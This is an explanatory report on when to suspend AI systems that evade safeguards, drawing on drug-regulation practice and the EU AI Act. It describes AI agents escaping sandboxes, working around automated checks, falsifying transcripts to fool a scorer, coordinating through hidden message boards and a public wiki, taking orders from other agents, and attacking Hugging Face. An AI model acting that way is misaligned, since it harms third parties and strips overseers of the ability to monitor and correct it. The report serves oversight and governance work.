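# When to suspend an AI system that does good but evades its safeguards

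## The decision, the four options and the comparison with medicines

Companies, hospitals and public agencies run AI systems under safeguards, which are rules, limits and monitoring that apply to the system or its developer. Sometimes a system that does measurable good turns out to have evaded them. Whoever is responsible for the system then has to decide whether to keep it running, restrict it, suspend it or withdraw it. Drug regulators have made similar decisions for decades about medicines that help many patients and injure some, and their practice is the most developed model to borrow from.

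OpenAI faced the decision in 2026. In May it announced that one of its internal models had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart, and he came to believe that this number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI (2026) reported that outside mathematicians had checked the proof and that one of them, Will Sawin, had shown that δ can be 0.014.

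The result was a real benefit by the standards of the field. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) verified a shorter version of the proof and published it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Thomas Bloom was more reserved, because a counterexample brings fewer new geometric tools than a proof of the conjecture would have. Few AI benefits are this easy to confirm, since the correctness of a proof does not depend on what else its author has done.

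OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which the company was trying out in limited, monitored internal use. In one test the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions told entrants to post on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those. To do so it had to get out of its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to keep it off outside networks. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one found a way out after about an hour. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other entrants had already read it. The breach seems to have helped some of them, since six later records in the contest cite the post.

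In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. An automated check blocked the first attempt. The model worked around the check, and its comments to the user described the workaround. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behavior. The company paused access to the model, then restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

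An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called the model "a well loved system" and said that taking it down had slowed the company's own work. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the remark in his newsletter, thezvi, and praised OpenAI for pausing the model anyway. But he objected that the company had improved the safeguards around the model without removing its tendency to evade them.

### The four options

- **Keep running.** The system stays in use on the same terms, although its developer may still have to explain or repair something.
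- **Restrict.** The system keeps running with fewer users, uses, permissions or hours, or under added checks.
- **Suspend.** The system stops for a time, with stated conditions for its return.
- **Withdraw.** The system's use ends, and nobody plans its return.

OpenAI suspended its model and then moved it to restricted use. Whether a measure is a suspension or a restriction can depend on engineering as much as on judgement. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, another leading AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards. The order called only for a restriction, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The resulting suspension did not fully end until 1 July.

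A violation is any breach of a safeguard, whether by accident, neglect or design. An evasion of oversight is a violation that stops overseers from seeing, checking or halting what the system does. The OpenAI model committed a violation when it posted to GitHub against instructions. It also evaded oversight when it got past the sandbox and worked around the automated check, because both barriers existed so that OpenAI could halt such steps. Working around the check was still an evasion even though the model was open about it, which surely made the conduct easier to find.

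The third term, benefit-risk balance, comes from medicine. It is a judgement of whether a product's benefits outweigh its harms for a stated use, compared with the available alternatives.

The decision to suspend an AI system is hard when people would miss its benefits and its breach leaves overseers less able to judge its harms. The record still includes the benefits but may be missing some of the harms. Two similar cases are much easier. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about doses and helps nobody, its operator should stop it. If a hospital's scheduling tool works well and in full view, but the hospital filed its annual report on the tool late, the hospital should file the report, and perhaps pay a fine, while the tool stays in use.

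### How regulators approve, watch and remove medicines

A company with a new drug tests it on animals and then, in three phases, on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phases II and III examine safety and effect in patients. The company sends its results to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in the European Union. The regulator's scientists review the results and decide whether the company may sell the drug for a stated use. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation. Its central feature is that the regulator both requires the tests and can veto what comes after them.

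All drugs, including approved ones, can have adverse effects, so the FDA counts a drug as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks (*Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products*, 2023). How much harm is tolerable depends on the disease and on what other treatments are available. For example, the EMA notes that a serious side effect may be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a painkiller. The FDA tolerates less risk in preventive medicines because the people who take them may be healthy.

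This is why regulators leave drugs with serious known harms on sale. Such a drug may work in patients whom no other treatment helps. Doctors may be able to identify the patients who would benefit most, or a lower dose may keep a meaningful benefit at less risk. Sometimes patients can tell early whether the drug is working, so those it doesn't help can stop before they have taken much of the risk. Withdrawing the drug entirely would protect some patients but deprive others of a treatment that helps them.

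When a regulator approves a drug, it knows less about the drug's risks than about its benefits. Trials are small and short, and some harms are too rare to show up in them, as the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012) explains. Sellers and regulators therefore keep monitoring the drug after sales begin. The EU's medicines law, *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2012), requires the seller to always have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, the tracking of a medicine's harms in use, and to keep checking whether the benefit-risk balance has changed. Regulators also collect reports of adverse events in their own databases.

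None of this works perfectly. Companies made 85 commitments to run follow-up studies of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later they had fulfilled 26, according to a count cited by Carpenter and Ezell.

When a concern about a marketed drug becomes serious in the EU, the European Commission, a member state or the seller can ask the EMA to re-examine the drug, which the EMA calls a referral. After most referrals, the Commission issues a decision to all member states. The EMA's *Referral procedures* lists measures available in urgent safety cases, including deleting an approved use, lowering the recommended dose, excluding some patients, suspending the authorisation and revoking it. These resemble the options for an AI system. The first three restrict the drug, and revocation corresponds to withdrawal. The FDA lists label changes, further studies and special safety programmes among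 its usual responses, and says that marketing withdrawal happens "rarely".

### Where the comparison holds

With most drugs, the same patient gets both the benefit and the risk, but some drugs, like AI, also put other people at risk. When the FDA assesses opioid painkillers, for example, it counts misuse and accidental exposure among people who weren't prescribed them. The long-task model helped OpenAI's staff and, through the Erdős result, mathematicians, but a model that can leave its sandbox puts outsiders at risk who never agreed to the test.

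The same property can also cause both benefit and harm. An anticoagulant prevents clots and causes bleeding by the same action. Similarly, OpenAI says that its model's persistence makes it useful but also gives it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a developer could remove the bad conduct without reducing the benefit.

The other strong similarity is that the seller supplies most of the evidence. The FDA judges a new drug largely on what the company submits. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that AI oversight is mostly retrospective and relies on information from the regulated firm, so it may become a formality. Nearly all the public information about OpenAI's pause comes from OpenAI.

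Drug regulators have ways to offset this. Clinical trials are hard to hide, and a company with new drugs in development needs to stay on good terms with the agency that will rule on them. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends that, as with drugs, adverse events be reported to the regulator instead of the provider, partly because the firm that deploys an AI system may itself be in breach. The paper also argues that regulators should watch the system as people use it, which may differ from the version that passed its tests.

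The United States has no AI equivalent of the FDA. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said in July 2026 that the administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). In its framework, the administration asks companies to share powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. AI companies mostly don't need permission to sell their products, as drug companies do, so the first decision about a misbehaving system tends to fall to the people who built or run it.

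### Where the comparison fails

A drug does not act against its overseers. It cannot discourage a doctor from reporting a side effect, so few reports are some evidence that the drug is causing little harm. They are much weaker evidence for a system that has already evaded oversight, because the same conduct could be keeping reports down. Perez argues that a sufficiently capable system can strategically evade or resist attempts to stop it. Testing is also less reliable. A tablet has the same chemistry in the pharmacy as in the trial, but Carpenter and Ezell worry that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use.

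AI systems can also change after testing, whereas a drug's composition stays fixed. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) identifies this as the main reason to treat the analogy with care, although researchers can still measure an AI system's effects without fully understanding how it works, as they do with drugs. Further training or new software around a model can change its behaviour overnight, so earlier test results may no longer apply to the system under review.

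This instability also means that developers can repair an AI system, whereas nobody can repair a molecule that damages the liver. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a filter that screens requests) to block the demonstrated bypass, and had its models back in general use within three weeks of the government's order. Suspension is therefore a more attractive option for AI than for most drugs, provided that the repair works.

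Copies of a model can all fail together. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another made contact and reached the open internet, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI paused training again in September after another escape, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*.

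Drugs usually harm patients one at a time, so injuries increase gradually and regulators get some warning, although a bad batch is an exception. Identical copies of an AI system may cause no harm for months and then cause many harms at once. The harm can spread further when competing firms rely on the same model, as financial firms increasingly do.

Regulators also know roughly what can go wrong with a drug. They have measured liver damage for decades, and they know where to look for it and what it does to the patient. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet list the possible harms of the most advanced AI models, let alone put probabilities on them. Their paper is about licensing models before release, and some of its other doubts, such as whether a regulator could spot secret development, matter less once a known system is running. The doubt about listing harms still fully applies.

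Finally, a drug's benefit-risk balance is tied to a stated use, and a general-purpose model may have no stated use. The OpenAI model proved a theorem and also entered a programming contest. A mathematician can use it without letting it post on public sites, while an engineer running it on live code may need to give it much broader permissions. A single verdict on the whole model would be like a single verdict on morphine for both surgery and headaches, so the person deciding has to say first which use is under review.

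## Establishing what was violated and by whom

The first account of an incident can be wrong in ways that change the decision. Perez notes that OpenAI at first described the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as the work of a single system that had strayed while pursuing a test score. Five weeks later it was clear that hundreds of agents had worked together. One stray run may point to a fault in that run, but when hundreds of copies cooperate, the fault more likely lies in the model or in how its developer trained and tested it.

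The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a piece of software into a working attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident and reported what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that the agents had set up for themselves. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. All of this happened during testing, but the agents broke into live servers at Hugging Face.

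### Preserving the records

Someone should copy the records before anyone repairs, restarts or retrains the system. The copy should include the system's instructions, its actions, any reasoning it wrote out, the exact model version and which safeguards were on. In early July, a week before the attack, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service and were also using it to leave one another messages. OpenAI replaced the service with a clean one, which wiped the messages, but according to its technical report, staff had first saved the old service's storage. Without that copy, the repair would have destroyed much of the evidence of how the agents came to cooperate.

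A saved record is much weaker evidence if the system could have changed it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts, and they were trying to fool it. Every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, however, reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs, so anyone relying on a log would need to know which kind it was.

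Records held by another organisation are safer. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions from its own logs, according to the law firm Steptoe. But the agents had gained administrator access to some of Hugging Face's systems, so even those logs may have been altered. Comparing records kept by different organisations helps. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations this way, when stolen credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

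Many transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read them. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they said they could not rule out that it had lied. They also said the job would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. An investigator who has the choice should use a model from a different developer.

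Operators can't rely on the law to specify what they must preserve when they stop an AI system. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found none that fully does so. A hospital or agency that buys an AI system would do well to settle this in the contract.

### Fixing the timeline

The dates of what the system did belong in the same list as the dates of what people noticed. OpenAI's report supplies most of them for the Hugging Face incident:

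- **12 May.** An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file it could not reach.
- **26 May.** Agents reached the open internet. An internal team saw some of this at about the same time.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop.
- **5 July.** After the agents' traffic crashed the internal service, staff found that agents had administrator control of it. They made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.
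- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet again, and started a new message board.
- **11 to 13 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face shut them out on the 13th and announced the intrusion on the 16th.
- **19 to 21 July.** An alert about other activity inside OpenAI led staff to the stolen credentials. OpenAI made the connection on the 20th and announced it on the 21st.

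OpenAI traced the attack four days after Hugging Face's announcement and a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The entries for May and June make the incident look like a habit that developed over two months while several people saw parts of it, rather than a sudden failure that OpenAI caught in under two weeks.

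### Searching for other runs and sites

A violation found in one place has often happened elsewhere, because copies of a model tend to behave alike. The search should cover other uses of the same model, closely related models, and anything the agents left behind. For example, OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the internal model's family, then found another version on 29 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access.

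Outsiders may find what a developer misses or keeps to itself. The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Nine days after the investigation's report appeared, Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters described another case in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. OpenAI's agents had turned DseWiki, a public German-language site for programmers, into a message board where they traded answers to their tasks and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI had meant to let the agents read the web but not write to it.

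A group of independent researchers found the activity in late August by searching the internet for traces of AI agents. They counted roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that the agents posted under 3,700 names they had given themselves. About half the names suggested a link to OpenAI, and nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The evidence of OpenAI's involvement was circumstantial until the company confirmed it.

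*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a summary of the researchers' findings by the software developer Simon Willison, lists test edits on another wiki on 11 May, the first posts on DseWiki on 24 May, and about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July. The activity lasted about six weeks on DseWiki, or seven and a half counting the earlier tests. Willison thought the agents were doing timed web research, while Ars Technica thought a test of hacking ability was more likely. On either reading, the agents were in training or testing at OpenAI, not in ordinary use, but the site they filled with posts belonged to someone else.

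Fortune (2026) reported that within days outsiders had found 12 more affected websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) put the total at 14 or more, and nobody had traced most of them to a company. A developer's own list of affected sites is a starting point, and the person deciding whether to suspend the system should ask who else has looked for them.

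### Asking who knew and when they reported it

The investigator needs to know when each person saw something, whom they told, and what that person did next. In the Hugging Face incident, the staff who handled the June alert had already linked the activity to an improvised message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board when they dealt with the damage in July. The outside investigators did not examine OpenAI's response, so this account relies on the company's word.

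A volunteer moderator was the first to notice the wiki activity, on 2 June, and deleted the posts as spam. The researchers later rebuilt them from the site's edit history. Visits from OpenAI's network addresses began on 21 June, according to SiliconANGLE, and the editing stopped the next day. That suggests someone at OpenAI knew by then. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said only that officials had learned of it weeks before the story appeared on 4 September. They also said that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider inquiry. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The company confirmed the incident on 5 September, eleven weeks after the first visits.

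OpenAI said it delayed disclosure because it had classed the wiki as misalignment, meaning that a model had behaved in ways its developer did not intend. It had classed the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and announced it within a day of making the connection. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports the company's view that no clear industry standard exists for disclosing misalignment. That view has some merit. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that the wiki fits neither category neatly. OpenAI has since partly filled the gap with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with six reports of unexpected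 or worrying behaviour from the previous six months.

OpenAI's two categories depend on whether anyone's security suffered. They don't record whether the system evaded oversight, which someone deciding its future most needs to know.

### Classifying the violation

Four questions produce a more useful description, and one incident may need several answers to each.

**What caused the violation?** In an *accident*, nobody meant to cross the boundary and the system did not recognise it. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the testing company Irregular, which believed the exercise was cut off from the internet. A setting was wrong, and the made-up target shared its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. *Conflicting instructions* are orders that the system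 cannot all follow, like those that sent OpenAI's long-task model to GitHub. Instructions can also omit the relevant rule, as in a UK AI Security Institute test that did not specify how agents were allowed to use the internet. A *known shortcut* is a route to the goal that developers already know systems take, such as looking up an answer instead of working it out. *Concealment* means that the system or the people around it hid what happened. If the evidence supports more than one cause, later decisions should be based on the most serious one.

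The simplest way to decide who committed a violation is to ask who was required to follow the safeguard. A developer that fails to report a known fault has broken its own duty. A hospital that turns off a system's activity log has committed a violation as the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The model commits the violation when it does something its instructions forbid. Finding that the model committed a violation does not clear the company that was supposed to contain the model.

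Some violations affect only a procedure, such as a filing deadline. Others affect what people rely on to notice harm, such as logs, alerts or the staff who read them. This distinction doesn't depend on the agent's purpose. An agent that falsifies a transcript to fool a scorer also misleads any human who reads it.

**Did the violation happen again after correction?** A repeat by another copy of the same model counts, because fixing a copy's surroundings does not change what the model has learned. OpenAI's July repairs lasted less than two days. The internal model had been in training during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were open.

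| | Hugging Face incident | Wiki incident |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Testing, with safeguards reduced | Training or testing |
| Cause | Known shortcut, with some concealment | Known shortcut, with some concealment |
| Who | The models, and OpenAI for weak containment | The models, and OpenAI for weak containment and late disclosure |
| What it touched | Means of noticing harm | Probably means of noticing harm |
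| Repeated after correction | Yes | Yes, after the moderator's deletions |

The agents on the wiki discussed ways to mask their behaviour, but it isn't publicly known how far they succeeded. They also made backup copies of pages when the moderator began deleting them.

The classification applies to a particular model in a particular setting, and OpenAI treated the two models in the Hugging Face attack very differently. It stopped all training and use of the internal model by 25 July but kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale. Customers get a version with its safeguards on, and OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the software and instructions it uses in its coding product cut the rate of such attacks to less than 1% of the original. This is a reasonable ground for treating the product differently from the version under test. However, OpenAI ran those experiments itself after the attack, and among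 the 5% of agents running on Sol, one ran code on a Hugging Face server and others copied private data.

### When two instructions conflict

ExploitGym required each agent to obtain a hidden piece of text, and to do so only by exploiting one named weakness. For many tasks this seems to have been impossible, so the developer had in effect given two instructions that the agents could not both follow. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

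Still, the agents could have respected the limit by reporting that the task was impossible. A system that stops when a job conflicts with a prohibition fails only at the job, so breaking the prohibition remains the model's violation. The developer is responsible for setting an impossible job, and sometimes also for rewarding the violation. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator powers over the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. Once training has rewarded a breach, it is hard to blame the model alone for the next one like it.

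Stopping does not help when both instructions are safeguards. Suppose a hospital tells a warning system to alert a nurse about every patient who may be deteriorating, but also to send no more than ten alerts per shift so that nurses keep paying attention. When an eleventh patient deteriorates during a shift, the system must break one of the rules. The hospital is responsible for that violation because it wrote both rules. It can fairly ask the system to make the conflict visible. If the system sends the eleventh alert and records that it passed the limit, the hospital can correct its rules. If the system drops the alert and doesn't record doing so, it has concealed the conflict, and the hospital may not find out until a patient comes to harm.

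Agents may also take orders from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that agents on the message board received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. OpenAI had trained the internal model to collaborate, which would help explain this, but the assignments were still invalid because no agent had the authority to widen another's task.

### Whether intent matters

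Experts disagreed about whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said they had not, because they were cheating at the job OpenAI had given them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair because their behaviour was so far from what OpenAI intended, even without malicious goals. Woodward's reading is not obviously more comforting, because if no malice is needed, any copy with a hard enough task might do the same.

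The agents' written reasoning gives some evidence of their motives. Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest, but had little time to check the results. Ninety-seven agents showed an interest in how the scorer worked. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The motive affects how the violation is classified, because an agent that studies the scorer in order to deceive it is preparing to conceal something, while one that copies an answer is taking a shortcut.

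Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but carried on. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. They found little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to hiding from automated checks.

A model's intent matters little to the people who have to limit the damage. The model in Irregular's test seems to have made an honest mistake, and the agents in OpenAI's test recorded their doubts, but in both cases a model broke into a third party's live system.

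The cause of a violation matters much more when judging whether a repair will hold. If a model attacked a real site because a setting was wrong and the names matched, correcting both should prevent a repeat. A model that looks for a way around each barrier will probably find the next gap too, as OpenAI's did in July. Concealment also weakens earlier evidence in the system's favour, because some of it may come from records the system could have altered.

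Nobody can observe a model's intent directly, and its written reasoning is an imperfect guide. One agent's reasoning during the attack included a question about whether its thoughts were being logged. Conduct is easier to establish because an investigator can check whether the system kept trying after a control blocked it, and whether its account of its actions matches records it could not access.

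## Deciding whether to stop at once: authority, evidence and speed

OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face attack about five weeks after tracing it to its own agents. An investigation like that takes weeks, but the person responsible for a system must decide much sooner whether it may keep running. An emergency stop is therefore based on incomplete evidence and lasts only until better evidence arrives. The final decision, made after the investigation, is whether the system returns, returns with restrictions or is shut down permanently.

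A hospital can reasonably stop an AI system on evidence too weak to justify withdrawing it, because a mistaken stop does less harm. If the hospital wrongly switches off a useful warning system for two weeks, its patients lose two weeks of help, whereas wrongly withdrawing the system would deprive them of that help permanently. A hospital that demanded full proof before any stop would have to leave the system running throughout the investigation, when it knows least about what the system has done.

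The lower standard is fair only if the stop is temporary. Without a date for review, an emergency stop can turn into a withdrawal that nobody had to justify. US drug law deals with this by offering the seller a quick hearing after an emergency suspension, while in every other case the seller can have a hearing first.

### Grounds for withdrawing a drug

Section 355(e) of title 21 of the United States Code lists five grounds on which the government, normally through the FDA, must withdraw a drug's approval. Three concern the drug itself: evidence shows that it is unsafe in its approved use, new evidence means that its safety no longer counts as proven, or there is no longer substantial evidence that it works. The fourth is missing patent information, and the fifth is an untrue statement of a material fact in the seller's application.

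The FDA may also withdraw approval for several other reasons, such as inadequate manufacturing. The reason in the statute closest to evasion of oversight is that the seller has repeatedly or deliberately failed to keep required records or file required reports, or has refused to let inspectors see the records.

Acting on the false statement or the missing records doesn't require proof that the drug hurt anyone, so a seller can't answer a charge of lying by pointing to the patients its drug has helped. If AI law had the same rule, a falsified safety test would by itself be a reason to act, however useful the system was.

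European law also distinguishes between the two kinds of reason. Under Article 116 of Directive 2001/83/EC, authorities must suspend, revoke or vary a drug's authorisation if the drug is harmful or doesn't work, if its benefit-risk balance is unfavourable, or if its composition is not what the seller declared. They may do the same if the details in the application are wrong or out of date, or if the seller has not met the conditions of the authorisation.

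The US and EU rules differ mainly in how much choice they give the regulator. As worded, the US statute requires withdrawal for an untrue statement of a material fact. EU law allows the authority to act on wrong particulars, and the authority can choose a milder measure than revocation. The EU approach seems a better model for AI, where violations range from an outdated document to a falsified log. It also lets the regulator avoid taking a good medicine from patients who had no part in the seller's lie. Its weakness is that the regulator may be lenient with the sellers whose products people would miss most.

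In the United States, a seller that disputes a drug's withdrawal can usually keep selling it during the dispute. Tavneos, for example, is still on sale while its seller contests its withdrawal. That delay is tolerable when the danger is small or uncertain, and the law provides an emergency power for other cases.

### The emergency power and phenformin

If the health secretary finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", the secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The secretary cannot delegate this decision, even to the FDA.

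The Code of Federal Regulations' *Imminent hazard to the public health* (1977) defines an imminent hazard as a situation in which the evidence shows a significant threat to health that "should be corrected immediately to prevent injury" and should not continue while a hearing takes place. The FDA's commissioner considers how many injuries to expect and how severe and lasting they would be. The government can declare the hazard at any point in the chain of events that might lead to harm, even before anyone has been injured.

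Joseph Califano was the first secretary to use the power, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. Phenformin lowered blood sugar in people with adult-onset diabetes who did not depend on insulin. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactic acid in the blood that killed about half of the people who developed it.

The danger was known by October 1976, when a committee of FDA advisers unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market. The manufacturers changed the label in January 1977. In April the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, asked Califano to use the emergency power, and in May FDA staff began an ordinary withdrawal, with hearings due in October. Califano suspended the drug on 25 July, 94 days after the petition, and gave sellers 90 days to end general marketing.

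Seven doctors and six patients sued to block the suspension. Corcoran (1977), in *Forsham v. Califano*, refused to block it. The judge's opinion sets out the FDA's estimates, which Califano had relied on:

- Between 0.25 and 4 of every 1,000 users would develop lactic acidosis each year.
- Between 4 and 60 patients would die of it each month.
- An ordinary withdrawal could take another six to twelve months, during which between 10 and 700 people could die.

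Califano also knew that Norway and Canada had stopped marketing the drug, that four other countries had reported cases, and that diabetes clinics in several major US hospitals no longer used it.

The doctors and patients argued that an imminent hazard had to be a sudden crisis, and that data the government had held for so long could not reveal one. Corcoran rejected both arguments. He held that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely during the time that ordinary proceedings would realistically take. Old data could support an emergency stop because the FDA had worked out the size of the risk only when it re-examined the data after a public hearing in May. Disagreement among respectable scientists did not rule out a stop, and neither did the possibility that other drugs on sale were equally dangerous. Better labels might have reduced the deaths eventually, but Califano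 could reasonably conclude that they would work too slowly.

The judge also accepted that an emergency suspension could allow exceptions and take effect after a delay. Califano had arranged for phenformin to remain available to a small number of patients for whom its benefits outweighed its risks, and the 90-day delay gave everyone else time to change treatment.

The ruling is good evidence of how much proof an emergency stop needs, but weaker evidence about phenformin itself. Judge Corcoran had to decide whether Califano had acted arbitrarily, and for that purpose he assumed that the death estimates were valid. He refused the government's request for a final judgment in its favour because important facts were still in dispute.

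### Putting Califano's questions to an AI system

Califano had judged the hazard by five criteria, and the court found nothing improper in them. Each has a counterpart for AI.

| What Califano considered | What to ask about an AI system |
|---|---|
| How severe the harm could be before ordinary proceedings end | What is the worst the system could do before the investigation ends, including to people who don't use it? |
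| How likely the drug is to cause that harm in that time | How likely is that, given that weakened oversight may have hidden earlier failures? |
| The risk to current patients of immediate removal, given other treatments and the steps needed to switch | Who relies on the system now, what would they use instead, and how long would the change take? |
| How likely the ordinary proceedings are to end in withdrawal | Will the investigation probably end with the system withdrawn or substantially changed? |
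| Other ways to protect the public | Would fewer users, fewer permissions or added checks protect people as well, and could the system get round them? |

Likelihood is the hardest to judge. The FDA could estimate phenformin's risk from the manufacturers' data, foreign research and hospital reports. When an AI system has evaded its monitoring, it may also have tampered with the evidence its overseer relies on. The overseer still has to estimate the undetected-failure risk, which is the chance per month of a serious failure that the weakened oversight would not catch in time. This estimate will often be a wide range. The FDA's highest figure was 15 times its lowest, but Califano could act because even the lowest, four deaths a month, was serious. Likewise, if the lowest believable estimate of harm from an AI system is worse than losing the system for a few weeks, the overseer should stop it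 without waiting for a better estimate.

Califano's fourth criterion needs adjusting because developers can repair AI systems. Taken literally, it would count against stopping a system that is likely to return after a repair, even though a quick repair makes stopping it less disruptive. The test should be whether the investigation is likely to find that the system should not have been running as it was.

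The fifth criterion is stricter for AI than for drugs because a system that has already worked around one automated check may work around another of the same kind, whereas a drug does nothing to undermine a new label. Added checks can replace stopping the system only if they work without its cooperation, as cutting off its network access entirely does.

An overseer who waits to suspend an AI system may also lose the ability to stop it, a risk that Califano did not face with phenformin. Each month of delay over phenformin might have led to deaths, but the government had the same power to suspend the drug in July as in April. An AI agent may resist being stopped, and Perez adds that it can corrupt the evidence needed to decide whether to stop it. If a violation has affected the shutdown controls or the logs, waiting for more evidence may leave the overseer with less evidence and less control.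 This is probably the best reason to stop an AI system sooner than a drug that poses a similar danger.

### What AI law allows in December 2026

Five provisions of the EU's AI Act concern stopping a system, but two of the most relevant do not apply yet. Those two are for high-risk systems, which include AI for listed uses, such as sorting emergency patients, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the regulated products. The other three apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the amended text.

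| Article | Who acts | What they must or may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that it has reason to think breaches the Act | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Must suspend use and tell the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
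| 79 | National authority | Evaluates a risky system and can require its correction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |
| 82 | National authority | Can require action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | European Commission | May request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |

If a European hospital discovers today that its AI system has evaded oversight, the AI Act does not require it to suspend the system, although medical or employment law may. Even after the high-risk rules take effect on their new dates, they will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

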